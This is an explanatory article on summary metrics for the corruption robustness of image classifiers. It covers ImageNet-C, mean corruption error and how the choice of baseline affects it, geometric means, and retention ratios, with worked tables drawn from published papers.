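# Summary metrics for corruption robustness: mean corruption error, relative robustness and their pitfalls

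## What corruption benchmarks measure

A corruption benchmark measures how much worse an image classifier performs when its input images are degraded. The evaluator runs test photographs through algorithms that imitate sensor noise, camera shake, fog or heavy file compression, then counts the classifier's mistakes on the degraded images. The standard example is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). It consists of degraded photographs from ImageNet, a collection of images in 1,000 object classes.

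One run of ImageNet-C yields 76 error rates per model, which the benchmark's own leaderboard reduces to two numbers. Different summaries of the same error rates can rank models differently. In the 2019 paper, ResNet-50 easily beats AlexNet, an older and much less accurate network, under one summary (76.7 against 100, where lower is better) but loses to it slightly under another (105.0 against 100).

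### Clean error, corruption types and severity levels

A classifier's top-1 error is the share of test images for which its highest-ranked class is wrong. Clean error is the top-1 error on the uncorrupted test images. On ImageNet, it is 43.5% for AlexNet and 23.9% for ResNet-50.

A corruption is a degradation, such as Gaussian noise or fog, that an algorithm applies without reference to the model under test. Each type of corruption has several severity levels, which in ImageNet-C run from 1 (mild) to 5 (strong). The levels are ordinal, so level 4 should be harder than level 2, but not necessarily twice as hard.

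Every corrupted image keeps the label of the clean photograph it came from. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) treats this one-to-one match between images as a distinguishing feature of corruption benchmarks. Other tests of generalization often use new images that have no clean counterpart, such as images in a different style. ImageNet-C keeps the objects and labels fixed, so a rise in error comes from the corruption.

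### Inside ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich chose 15 corruption types in four groups, and added one extra type per group for validation.

| Group | Test corruptions | Extra type |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise | Speckle noise |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Spatter |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression | Saturate |

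Shot noise comes from the discrete nature of light. Impulse noise is a colour version of salt-and-pepper speckling, and bit errors can cause it. Elastic transformation stretches or squeezes small regions of the image, and spatter imitates rain or mud on a lens. Hendrycks and Dietterich also varied the corruptions within a level where they could. For example, each foggy image gets its own cloud of fog. They applied every type at every level to ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, for a total of 3.75 million test images according to *Improving the robustness of ImageNet classifiers using elements of human visual cognition* (2019).

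Each severity level is a parameter setting in code. YAMLE, a machine-learning library, includes an adapted copy of the ImageNet-C code that shows these settings. For full-size images, Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.38 at the five levels, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The contrast corruption keeps 40, 30, 20, 10 and 5% of each pixel's distance from the image's mean colour. JPEG compression uses quality settings of 25, 18, 15, 10 and 7, so image quality is low even at level 1.

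The settings also change with image size. For images up to 32 pixels wide, such as those in the CIFAR-10 benchmark, the strongest Gaussian noise in the same code has a standard deviation of 0.10, which is below level 2 for full-size images. "Severity 5" therefore does not mean the same thing across datasets. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018) also reported, in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, the draft that the 2019 paper replaced, that scores on 32 × 32 images did not predict corruption robustness on larger ones.

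The benchmark is meant to test models on corruptions they have not seen, because a model trained on the test corruptions could look more robust than it would be on new ones. The 2018 draft therefore ruled out training on any of the 75 combinations of corruption type and severity level. The 2019 paper is slightly less strict. It tells researchers not to train on the ImageNet-C corruptions, but calls the practice "discouraged" and asks anyone who does so to disclose it. Researchers can tune on the four extra corruption types instead. The protocol also permits training with other distortions, including uniform noise, which is fairly lenient given that three of the 15 test types are noise.

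Two papers' ImageNet-C results can differ even before averaging because the papers used different versions of the images. Hendrycks and Dietterich released the images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so a picture with Gaussian noise also carries some compression damage. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) reports that an InceptionV3 network trained with Gaussian noise was 57% accurate on level-5 Gaussian noise when the researchers added the noise in memory, but 10% accurate on the released files. Ecosyste.ms' *Corruption and Perturbation Robustness*, a copy of the README from the official code repository, states a strong preference for the released files, so that evaluation is "deterministic and consistent". TensorFlow's dataset catalogue has a version that users regenerate themselves, with the randomness fixed.

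### The table behind the score

The raw result for one model is a grid of error rates for 15 corruption types at five severity levels, plus the clean error. Few papers print the grid, but *Encoding Robustness to Image Style via Adversarial Feature Perturbations* (2020) does so for a network trained with AugMix, which blends several randomly altered copies of each training image. Five of the 15 rows follow, in per cent error. The last column gives row means calculated from the published, rounded values.

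| Corruption type | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shot noise | 33 | 42 | 55 | 77 | 88 | 59.0 |
| Frosted glass blur | 39 | 50 | 74 | 78 | 84 | 65.0 |
| Frost | 35 | 50 | 62 | 64 | 71 | 56.4 |
| Brightness | 25 | 26 | 29 | 33 | 40 | 30.6 |
| Elastic transformation | 31 | 53 | 37 | 48 | 71 | 48.0 |

Error changes with severity differently from row to row. At level 3, brightness barely raises this model's error, while glass blur has already raised it to 74%. Elastic transformation causes more error at level 2 than at levels 3 and 4. The code suggests this is because the five levels cover two rather different distortions. Part of the corruption is a random warp of the whole image, and in YAMLE's copy the range of that warp falls from a fifth of the image's width at level 2 to a fiftieth at level 3, where fine local distortion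 takes over.

### Reducing the table to one number

Anyone who wants a single score from such a grid has four decisions to make:

1. how to weight the severity levels;
2. how to weight the corruption types;
3. whether to divide by the errors of a baseline model;
4. whether to subtract, or divide by, the model's clean performance.

Averages usually give all five severity levels equal weight, which yields an error of 51.8% on the five rows above. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), which concerns models that adjust themselves during testing, uses only level 5 and cites earlier work that did the same. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves level 5 out, on the grounds that the degradation often hides the object. On the same five rows, the model's average error is 70.8% with level 5 alone and 47.1% without it (again arithmetic on rounded values). Both rules are sensible, since level 5 leaves the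 most room for a method to show an improvement, and an image in which nobody can find the object is a poor test of recognition. But the scores are not comparable, and a reader who sees only "error on ImageNet-C" cannot tell which rule was used.

Giving each corruption type equal weight favours the larger groups of types. Noise has three of the 15 types, so it gets 20% of the total weight, while each of the other groups gets about 27%. The list of types can also grow. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) averages accuracy over all the types, including the extra ones that Hendrycks and Dietterich set aside for validation. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) uses 38 corruption conditions because it counts most types twice, once with the corruption applied in memory and once with the released image files.

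Corruption types differ in difficulty. AlexNet's error, averaged over the five levels, is 56.5% on brightness and 92.3% on impulse noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore use AlexNet as a baseline, dividing a model's summed error on each type by AlexNet's before averaging over the types. The result is the mean corruption error, or mCE. This division can change which corruption the model appears to handle worst. The AugMix network's error is 59.0% on shot noise and 48.0% on elastic transformation. Relative to AlexNet's error, however, elastic transformation is worse, at 74% compared with 66% for shot noise (calculated from the rounded figures).

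"Relative" corruption error means different things in different papers, so a reader has to look up the formula each time. *PushPull-Net* (2024) defines an "absolute" mean corruption error, which uses no baseline, and a mean of "relative" corruption errors, which are measured against a baseline model. In Hendrycks and Dietterich's paper, a relative corruption error also takes clean error into account.

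The last decision is how to define robustness. A model can do well on corrupted images because corruption hardly affects it, or because it was very accurate to begin with. Average corrupted error, the plain mean over the grid, does not distinguish between the two. Subtracting clean error from it gives the error that corruption adds, in percentage points. Dividing corrupted accuracy by clean accuracy gives the share of clean accuracy that the model keeps. The repository's leaderboard lists a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix at 22.47% clean error. If that is also the clean error of the network in the table, its average glass blur error of 65.0% is 42.5 points above its clean error, and it keeps about 45% of its clean accuracy. All three figures describe the same performance on the same images.

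### What the average is an average of

Hendrycks and Dietterich do say what the weights should stand for. They define the corruption robustness of a classifier $f$ as

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of ordinary images $x$ with labels $y$, and $C$ is a set of corruption functions. The inner probability is the classifier's accuracy on images corrupted by $c$. The outer expectation averages this accuracy over corruptions, weighting each by $\mathbb{P}_C(c)$, its approximate frequency in the real world.

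The benchmark gives every corruption type equal weight and every severity level equal weight within its type, so each of the 75 combinations counts for 1/75 of a plain average. Level-5 impulse noise counts as much as a slight change of brightness, although few cameras will record the two equally often. Equal weights are a reasonable convention for comparing models when nobody knows where they will run. But the score is not an estimate of the error rate in any particular deployment, because the weights do not reflect how often each corruption occurs there.

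Corruption robustness measures a model's average error over a fixed range of degradations that nobody chose with that model in mind. Adversarial robustness concerns the worst case, which is whether any image within a small distance of the clean one causes an error, even if an attacker would have to search for it.

Researchers have extended the design of ImageNet-C from classification to object detection, segmentation, 3D perception and, more recently, vision-language models, which give text answers to questions about images. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tests 11 such models in 133 settings, made up of 42 corruptions at three severities each and seven on-off transforms such as a vertical flip. On MMBench, a test of visual perception and reasoning, low-severity glass blur lowers the accuracy of nine of the models by an average of 8.1 percentage points, while a high-severity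 change in brightness lowers it by 1.6. Severity labels can therefore be used, at best, to rank settings of the same corruption, not to compare different corruptions.

A vision-language model can often guess an answer from the question alone, so Saxena and colleagues divide each drop in accuracy by a new denominator, the accuracy gained from seeing the image. On MMMU-Pro, a harder test with ten options per question, the small model Qwen3-VL-4B gains only 7.1 points from seeing the image, and its mean score on this measure is −6.8%. Taken literally, this means corruption improved its accuracy, but the improvement is only about half a point, or two to three of the 532 questions sampled.

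## Mean corruption error and the choice of baseline model

ResNet-50's mean corruption error (mCE) of 76.7 means that, averaged over the 15 corruption types, it makes 76.7% as many errors as AlexNet on the same images. The score is a ratio and can exceed 100, but it is easy to mistake for an error rate because researchers usually print it as a percentage.

### The formulas, and one corruption error worked out

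Let $E^{f}_{s,c}$ be the top-1 error of model $f$ on corruption type $c$ at severity level $s$. Hendrycks and Dietterich define the model's corruption error (CE) on that type as

$$\mathrm{CE}^{f}_{c}=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{f}_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

and the mean corruption error as the average over the 15 types:

$$\mathrm{mCE}^{f}=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\mathrm{CE}^{f}_{c}$$

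Take ResNet-50 on Gaussian noise. AlexNet's error on this corruption, averaged over the five levels, is 88.6%, so its five error rates add up to about 443 points. ResNet-50 has a published CE of 80, so its own five error rates must add up to about 80% of that, or 355 points. Its mean error on Gaussian noise is therefore about 70.9%. (The paper rounds each CE to a whole number, so the true figure could lie anywhere from 70.5% to 71.4%.)

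The formula sums a model's error rates over the five severity levels before it divides by AlexNet's total. AlexNet therefore affects the relative weights of the 15 corruption types but not those of the severity levels within a type. Dividing at each level and averaging the five quotients would give the mild levels extra weight, because AlexNet makes fewer errors there and the denominators would be smaller.

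The same calculation works for every corruption type. In the table below, AlexNet's errors and ResNet-50's CEs come from Hendrycks and Dietterich. The other two columns are calculated from those rounded values, and the text after the table explains the weights.

| Corruption type | AlexNet mean error (%) | ResNet-50 CE | ResNet-50 mean error (%) | Share of weight in mCE (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
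| Gaussian noise | 88.6 | 80 | 70.9 | 5.8 |
| Shot noise | 89.4 | 82 | 73.3 | 5.8 |
| Impulse noise | 92.3 | 83 | 76.6 | 5.6 |
| Defocus blur | 82.0 | 75 | 61.5 | 6.3 |
| Frosted glass blur | 82.6 | 89 | 73.5 | 6.2 |
| Motion blur | 78.6 | 78 | 61.3 | 6.6 |
| Zoom blur | 79.8 | 80 | 63.9 | 6.5 |
| Snow | 86.7 | 78 | 67.6 | 5.9 |
| Frost | 82.7 | 75 | 62.0 | 6.2 |
| Fog | 81.9 | 66 | 54.1 | 6.3 |
| Brightness | 56.5 | 57 | 32.2 | 9.1 |
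| Contrast | 85.3 | 71 | 60.6 | 6.0 |
| Elastic transformation | 64.6 | 85 | 54.9 | 8.0 |
| Pixelation | 71.8 | 77 | 55.3 | 7.2 |
| JPEG compression | 60.7 | 77 | 46.7 | 8.5 |

ResNet-50's average corrupted error, the plain mean of the fourth column, is 61.0%. AlexNet's is 78.9%.

### What the division does

Dividing by AlexNet's error adjusts for the difficulty of each corruption by giving equal credit for equal proportional reductions in error. A model that makes a quarter fewer errors than AlexNet on a corruption has a CE of 75, whether that means removing 23 percentage points of error, as on impulse noise, or 14, as on brightness. This makes sense if a point of error is harder to remove when fewer errors are left.

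However, difficulty depends on the model as well as on the corruption. AlexNet makes more errors on low-contrast images (85.3%) than on images with glass blur (82.6%), but ResNet-50 makes far more errors on glass blur (73.5%) than on low contrast (60.6%). Dividing by AlexNet's error rate therefore corrects for how difficult each corruption is for AlexNet, which is only a rough guide to its difficulty for later networks.

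Writing $\bar{E}^{f}_{c}$ for the model's mean error on type $c$ and $b_c$ for the baseline's, the score becomes

$$\mathrm{mCE}^{f}=\sum_{c=1}^{15}\frac{1}{15\,b_c}\,\bar{E}^{f}_{c}$$

Mean corruption error (mCE) is a weighted sum of the model's errors, with each weight inversely proportional to the baseline's error on that corruption. With AlexNet as the baseline, one point of error on brightness counts 0.923/0.565 = 1.63 times as much as one point on impulse noise. Removing one point of error lowers mCE by 0.118 on brightness and by 0.072 on impulse noise.

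The last column of the table gives these weights as shares of the total. If all types counted equally, each would have 6.7%. Brightness has 9.1%, JPEG compression 8.5% and elastic transformation 8.0%, while the three types of noise have less than 6% each. Together, the noise types have about 17% of the weight in mCE, compared with 20% in a plain average.

The 15 weights are fixed and add up to about 1.293, so dividing an mCE by 1.293 gives a weighted average of the model's error rates, using the shares in the table. For ResNet-50 this is 59.3%, slightly below its plain average of 61.0%. Hendrycks and Dietterich's own definition of robustness weights each corruption by how often it occurs. Under that definition, using AlexNet as the baseline amounts to assuming that brightness changes are 1.63 times as common as impulse noise. That ratio comes from AlexNet's error rates, not from an estimate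 of how often either corruption occurs in camera images.

Dividing by AlexNet's error also limits how high the score can go. A model that misclassified every image would have an mCE of 129. Its CE would be 177 on brightness but only 108 on impulse noise, because AlexNet already gets 92% of the impulse noise images wrong. CE can therefore rise far above 100 on easy corruptions but only slightly above it on hard ones. SqueezeNet, a compact network with slightly lower clean error than AlexNet (41.8% versus 43.5%), is an example. Its mCE is 104.4, and roughly half of the excess over 100 comes from JPEG compression, where its CE is 134. Its CE on Gaussian noise is only 107, but the highest possible value there is 113.

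### Testing "any baseline will do"

Hendrycks and Dietterich write that "any baseline will do", even one that errs on every image. With that baseline, every denominator is 1 and the score is the plain average of the errors. To test their claim, the next table lists scores for the seven networks in their main comparison under three baselines. Only the AlexNet column is published; the other two are calculated from the rounded CEs. "BN" stands for batch normalization, a method of rescaling a network's internal signals during training.

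| Network | mCE, AlexNet as baseline | Score, 100% error as baseline | Score, ResNet-50 as baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 61.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-19 with BN | 81.6 | 64.5 | 106.1 |
| ResNet-18 | 84.7 | 66.9 | 110.3 |
| VGG-19 | 88.9 | 70.2 | 115.8 |
| VGG-11 | 93.5 | 73.8 | 121.9 |
| AlexNet | 100.0 | 78.9 | 131.5 |
| SqueezeNet | 104.4 | 82.1 | 137.0 |

The seven networks rank in the same order in all three columns. ResNet-50 has the lowest error on all 15 corruption types, and since all the weights are positive, no choice of baseline could put another network ahead of it. A new baseline with 20% lower error than AlexNet on every type would also leave the ranking unchanged, because it would multiply all the scores by the same number. A new baseline can change the order of two models only if each is better than the other on some corruptions and the baseline's errors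 are not proportional to AlexNet's.

For example, suppose a benchmark has two corruptions, noise and altered brightness. Model X errs on 60% of noisy images and 40% of images with altered brightness. Model Y errs on 72% and 30%, respectively.

| Model | Noise error (%) | Brightness error (%) | Score with baseline errors (90, 50) | Score with baseline errors (60, 60) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
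| X | 60 | 40 | 0.733 | 0.833 |
| Y | 72 | 30 | 0.700 | 0.850 |

Y wins with one baseline and X wins with the other, although neither model has changed. X's error is 12 points lower on noise and 10 points higher on brightness, so X wins whenever $12/b_{\text{noise}} > 10/b_{\text{brightness}}$, that is, when the ratio of the baseline's noise error to its brightness error is below 1.2. That ratio is 1.63 for AlexNet's errors on impulse noise and brightness, so Y would win, and 1 for a baseline that errs on everything, so X would win.

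The remark is true of the seven networks in the 2019 table but not in general. Those networks differ mainly in architecture, and the stronger ones tend to be better on most corruption types. Researchers who try to improve robustness often change the training data instead. This can help with some corruptions and hurt with others, and the choice of baseline then matters to the comparison.

### Two models, each worse than the other

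Average accuracy and mCE can rank two models in opposite orders. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) reports an example on CIFAR-10-C, a set of small corrupted images in ten classes. The paper tested several versions of one network, including one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training, which uses images altered on purpose to fool the network. The adversarially trained network was more accurate on corrupted images, averaging 81.0% against 77.3%, but had a worse mCE, at 108 against 100, with the ordinary network as the baseline.

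The ordinary network is a strong baseline, but its errors vary widely between corruptions. It misclassifies 5.1% of images with altered brightness and 45.7% of images with impulse noise, so a point of error on brightness counts nine times as much as a point on impulse noise. Adversarial training raised the brightness error by 7.9 points, to 13.0%, and lowered the impulse noise error by 14.5 points, to 31.2%. In the average of ratios, the loss on brightness outweighs the gain on impulse noise by nearly five to one. Fog has a similar effect, because its error rose from 10.0% to 27.4%. Over the 13 corruption types other than brightness and fog, the adversarially trained network's errors average 84% of the ordinary network's. All these figures are calculated from the published accuracies.

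If the adversarially trained network is the baseline instead, the ordinary network's mCE, calculated from the same table, is about 120. Each network therefore scores worse than the other when the other is the baseline, the adversarially trained one by 8% and the ordinary one by 20%. Wang and colleagues explain in their survey that an mCE above 1 (100 on the percentage scale) means a model is less robust than the baseline, which would make each of these networks less robust than the other.

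The choice of baseline can change which of two models looks better, because doubling the baseline's error raises the ratio by 1, while halving it lowers the ratio by only 0.5. If a model doubles the baseline's error on one corruption and halves it on another, its mean ratio is (2 + 0.5)/2 = 1.25. Swapping the two models gives the same mean. The baseline's own ratio is always 1, so the other model looks 25% worse in both cases.

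A geometric mean does not have this problem. It multiplies the $n$ ratios together and takes the $n$-th root, so the baseline's errors separate out:

$$\left(\prod_{c=1}^{n}\frac{\bar{E}^{f}_{c}}{b_c}\right)^{1/n}=\frac{\left(\prod_{c}\bar{E}^{f}_{c}\right)^{1/n}}{\left(\prod_{c}b_c\right)^{1/n}}$$

The denominator on the right is the same for every model, so it changes the scale of the scores but not the order of the models. In the invented case, Y's geometric mean is 0.949 times X's with either baseline. In Yin and colleagues' table, the adversarially trained network scores 0.933 with the ordinary network as the baseline, and the ordinary network scores 1/0.933, or 1.072, with the adversarially trained one as the baseline. The adversarially trained network ranks better in both cases, as it does by the plain average.

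The plain average and the geometric mean can still disagree. In the invented case, X has the lower plain average (50% error against 51%), but Y has the lower geometric mean. The geometric mean needs no baseline, but it makes a rather strong assumption about what should count, namely that any tenfold reduction in error counts equally. With 15 corruption types, lowering the error on one of them from 1% to 0.1% reduces the geometric mean by 14%, and so does lowering it from 90% to 9%, although the second improvement lowers the average error 90 times as much. If a model makes no errors on one corruption, its geometric mean is zero however badly it does on the other 14. This sensitivity to small errors hardly matters for ImageNet-C models with errors of 30% or more on every corruption, but it would matter on easier benchmarks, where some errors are already close to zero.

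A geometric mean also can't be interpreted as an expected error, because no single set of corruption frequencies makes the two equal for every model. A plain average is the expected error when all corruptions are equally common. mCE divided by 1.293 is the expected error under an odd set of frequencies, in which each corruption's frequency is inversely proportional to AlexNet's error on it.

A model's errors can also be summed over all 15 corruption types and divided by the baseline's sum, which keeps a baseline without letting it affect the ranking. ResNet-50 scores 77.3 against AlexNet on this measure, close to its mCE of 76.7. The ranking is always the same as that of the plain average error. However, equal proportional improvements on different corruption types no longer count equally, as they do when the errors are divided type by type. That property was the reason for dividing type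 by type.

The choice of baseline matters more when the baseline's errors vary widely across corruptions. AlexNet's errors are high on every corruption, and the largest is only 1.63 times the smallest. That ratio is 2.4 for ResNet-50 and 9 for the ordinary network on CIFAR-10-C. Yin and colleagues' ImageNet results fit this pattern. The ordinary network's errors on 12 corruptions range from 30% to 63%, and a version that filters out fine detail before classifying an image does better with either network as the baseline. It scores 0.99 relative to the ordinary network, which scores 1.05 relative to it. Corruptions on which the baseline has low error dominate the score, so replacing AlexNet with a modern, accurate network would make mCE less stable.

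Normalizing by a baseline can also separate models with nearly equal average accuracy. On CIFAR-10-C, the network with the detail filter and a network trained with Gaussian noise have average corrupted accuracies of 83.0% and 82.9%, but their mCEs are 89 and 98. The noise-trained network is much better on noisy images and much worse on low-contrast ones, of which it misclassifies 43%, compared with 18% for the ordinary network.

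### Dividing accuracies instead of errors

Other benchmarks have borrowed the design and chosen their own reference models. *MSC-Bench* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tests perception systems for self-driving cars that combine cameras with lidar, which measures distance using laser light. It applies 16 kinds of corruption at three severities. A model's score for each kind is its total accuracy divided by the baseline's, minus 1, so the baseline scores 0 and higher is better. The baseline is BEVFusion for 3D object detectors and MapTR for systems that draw road maps.

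The choice between errors and accuracies matters as much as the choice of baseline model. Dividing by the baseline's errors gives the most weight to easy corruptions, where those errors are smallest, while dividing by its accuracies gives the most weight to hard ones. AlexNet correctly classifies 43.5% of images with altered brightness and 7.7% of images with impulse noise. In an average of accuracy ratios with AlexNet as the baseline, a percentage point on impulse noise would therefore count 5.6 times as much as one on brightness. In mCE, which divides by AlexNet's errors, a percentage point on brightness counts 1.63 times as much as one on impulse noise.

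ResNet-50's improvement over AlexNet looks quite different when measured by errors than when measured by accuracy, though both descriptions are correct. By errors, it improves most on brightness (a CE of 57), and impulse noise is one of its weaker results (83). By accuracy, it is right about three times as often as AlexNet on impulse noise but only 1.6 times as often on brightness (calculated from rounded values).

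In Liu and colleagues' results for road maps, the HIMap system does worse than MapTR on 8 of the 16 corruption types, yet its average score is 4.27% higher, because large relative gains on some corruptions can outweigh losses on as many others. Snow is the hardest corruption for the four systems, which all score between 19 and 24 on a 100-point accuracy measure. A difference of a few points on snow changes the average far more than the same difference on a mild corruption.

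### One name for several quantities

Two mCE figures are comparable only if they share a baseline, a set of corruptions and a set of image files, and papers differ on all three. *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* (Gontijo Lopes, Yin and colleagues, 2019) reports two versions side by side. The column "Original mCE" uses AlexNet as the baseline and the 15 corruptions in the released files. The column "mCE" uses the paper's own ResNet-50, trained with only flips and crops as augmentation, as the baseline, and 12 corruptions without the released files' extra JPEG compression. That ResNet-50 scores 0.753 in the first column and 1.00 in the second. A reader who mistook the second figure for the usual mCE would conclude that ResNet-50 was no better than AlexNet.

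The two columns also rank some models differently, as the table below shows for three of the ResNet-50s. Dropblock randomly switches off whole regions of a network's internal signals during training.

| Training | "Original mCE" | "mCE" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flips and crops only | 0.753 | 1.00 |
| With Gaussian noise | 0.739 | 0.898 |
| With Dropblock | 0.734 | 0.971 |

Dropblock beats noise training in one column and loses clearly in the other. The paper's results for each corruption suggest that the change of baseline, though the most visible difference between the two mCEs, is not the main cause of this reversal. With the released files and all 15 corruptions, replacing only AlexNet with the ResNet-50 baseline gives the noise-trained network an mCE of about 0.98 (calculated from the rounded CEs). Most of the advantage in the published 0.898 must therefore come from the different image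 files and the shorter list of corruptions.

On CIFAR-10, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues use a separate baseline for each architecture. The Wide ResNet and the Shake-Shake network therefore both start at 1.000, and the best training method lowers their scores to 0.797 and 0.713 respectively. The method helped the Shake-Shake network more relative to its baseline, but we can't tell from these scores which of the two final networks makes fewer errors.

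Fischer and Alemi (2020), in *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, note that researchers use slightly different pipelines for ImageNet-C and that they took both their AlexNet errors and their form of the data from Yin and colleagues. Their CIFAR-10 scores, also called mCE, use Yin and colleagues' baseline network instead of AlexNet, so a single paper can contain mCEs on two unrelated scales. Fischer and Alemi explain this and print the plain average error next to the ImageNet mCEs.

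Software can introduce the same kind of mismatch without the user noticing. OpenMMLab's image classification toolkit stores AlexNet's 15 errors as constants with six decimal places in *mmcls.evaluation.metrics.corruption_error*. They exactly match the values in *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021). The constants save users from running AlexNet again, but they are its errors on one set of files, and the function divides by them even if the user has generated new images.

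The function also averages over whichever corruptions are in its input. For Hendrycks and Dietterich's ResNet-50, it would report an mCE of about 69 on the four weather types alone and about 82 on the three noise types alone. It groups images by corruption without checking which severity levels are present. If someone supplied only level-5 images, it would divide the level-5 error by AlexNet's average over all five levels and still label the result "mCE".

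Some papers use the name mCE for a metric that has no baseline. *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* (Guo, Bao and colleagues, 2021) defines mCE as the model's error on a corruption, averaged over severity levels, and acknowledges that this differs from the original definition. Averaged over the 15 corruption types, ResNet-50 would score 61.0 under this definition. ResNeXt-101, a larger and more accurate network, has a published mCE of 62.2 under Hendrycks and Dietterich's original definition. Comparing these two numbers directly would rank ResNet-50 first, even though it is the weaker network.

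If a paper uses the standard AlexNet baseline and reports AlexNet's mCE, that value should be exactly 100. If another network has exactly 100, that network is probably the baseline. If no model does, the reader has to find the formula, and can also check the score of a ResNet-50 with ordinary training, which should be in the mid-70s on the released ImageNet-C files if the baseline is AlexNet.

### What a ratio to AlexNet still conveys

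AlexNet still works as a unit of measurement, although it dates from 2012 and nobody would now choose it for classifying images. An mCE of 50 means that a model makes half as many errors as AlexNet, on average over the corruption types.

The best argument for keeping AlexNet as the baseline is that new scores remain comparable with published ones. Orhan (2019), in *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models*, tested networks pretrained on about a billion Instagram images with noisy labels and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. The largest had an mCE of 45.7, a record at the time. Orhan could compare this with the 60.4 of Gontijo Lopes and colleagues' best network and the 62.2 of Hendrycks and Dietterich's ResNeXt-101 without running either network, because all three scores use AlexNet's errors as the denominator. Gontijo Lopes and colleagues give the same reason for keeping AlexNet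 in their "Original mCE" column, although they preferred another baseline for their other comparisons.

| Network | mCE | Weighted average error (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNeXt-101 (32x8d), ImageNet only | 66.6 | 51.5 |
| ResNeXt-101 (64x4d), ImageNet only | 62.2 | 48.1 |
| ResNet-200 with Patch Gaussian | 60.4 | 46.7 |
| ResNeXt-101 (32x8d), Instagram and ImageNet | 51.7 | 40.0 |
| ResNeXt-101 (32x48d), Instagram and ImageNet | 45.7 | 35.3 |

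The codes in brackets describe each network's internal layout and width. The right-hand column divides each mCE by 1.293 to put it on the scale of an error rate. Even the 2019 record corresponds to misclassifying more than a third of the corrupted images. The models in the first and fourth rows share an architecture but differ in training data, so Orhan could attribute the gain of 14.9 mCE points, or about 11.5 percentage points of error, to the Instagram images.

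The conversion also helps in judging small differences, since one point of mCE is about 0.77 points of weighted error. Two models whose mCEs differ by half a point differ by less than 0.4 points in error, which may be less than the effect of regenerating the images or training the network a second time. Hendrycks and Dietterich report an mCE of 76.7 for a ResNet-50 and Gontijo Lopes and colleagues report 75.3, although both networks had ordinary training and their clean accuracies are within half a point of each other.

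A fixed baseline need not be AlexNet. Any agreed set of 15 weights would keep scores comparable over time just as well, including equal weights, which require no baseline model. But if the weights changed now, older scores would remain on the old scale, and readers could convert them only where the paper had printed all 15 CEs. Multiplying each CE by AlexNet's error for that corruption type gives the model's own error, and the tables above depend on this calculation. Readers can also use the 15 values to check whether the baseline could affect how two models rank. If one model has lower error on every type, it ranks ahead under any baseline. Otherwise, readers can try a few baselines and see whether the order changes.

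Like the plain average, mCE does not separate robustness from clean accuracy. ResNet-50's clean error is 19.6 points lower than AlexNet's, but its average corrupted error is only 17.9 points lower.

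## Measures of accuracy loss relative to clean performance

Suppose corruption adds 30 percentage points of error to two classifiers whose clean errors are 20% and 40%. Their errors on corrupted images are then 50% and 70%, so average corrupted error and mCE are both lower for the first classifier, even though corruption raised both classifiers' error by the same amount. To isolate the effect of corruption, researchers compare a model's corrupted performance with its own clean performance, using either the difference or the ratio. These two measures can rank the same models quite differently.

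### Absolute drop, retention ratio and relative mCE

Let $A_{\text{clean}}$ be a model's accuracy on clean images and $A_{\text{corr}}$ its mean accuracy over all corruption types and severity levels. The absolute drop $D$ is the difference between them in percentage points, and the retention ratio $R$ is the quotient:

$$D=A_{\text{clean}}-A_{\text{corr}},\qquad R=\frac{A_{\text{corr}}}{A_{\text{clean}}}=1-\frac{D}{A_{\text{clean}}}$$

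ResNet-50 has a clean accuracy of 76.1% and a mean accuracy of about 39.0% on ImageNet-C, so it drops about 37 points and retains about 51% of its accuracy. (Mean corrupted accuracies for ImageNet-C networks, here and below, are arithmetic on rounded corruption errors.)

Relative mCE is the measure that Hendrycks and Dietterich proposed for the same purpose. It takes a model's rise in error on each corruption type, divides it by AlexNet's rise on that type, and averages the 15 quotients. With $\bar{E}^{f}_{c}$ for the model's mean error on type $c$ over the five severity levels, the quotient for one type is

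$$\text{Relative CE}^{f}_{c}=\frac{\bar{E}^{f}_{c}-E^{f}_{\text{clean}}}{\bar{E}^{\text{AlexNet}}_{c}-E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}}$$

AlexNet scores 100 by construction and lower is better. A model that lost nothing to corruption would score 0.

The retention ratio needs no baseline model. Its denominator is the same for every corruption, so the average of the ratios over corruption types equals the ratio of the averages. This avoids the weighting problems of mCE.

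The ratio of corrupted to clean performance has a different name in almost every paper that uses it. Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, call it relative performance under corruption (rPC), with mean performance under corruption (mPC) as its numerator. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2020) call it the "robustness score" in *Addressing Neural Network Robustness with Mixup and Targeted Labeling Adversarial Training*, and Liu and colleagues call it the "resilience score" in their driving benchmark. Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2026) call it "relative robustness" in *Robust Onion*, but the 2020 study of natural distribution shifts had already used that term for the increase in accuracy on shifted images that results from a change in training.

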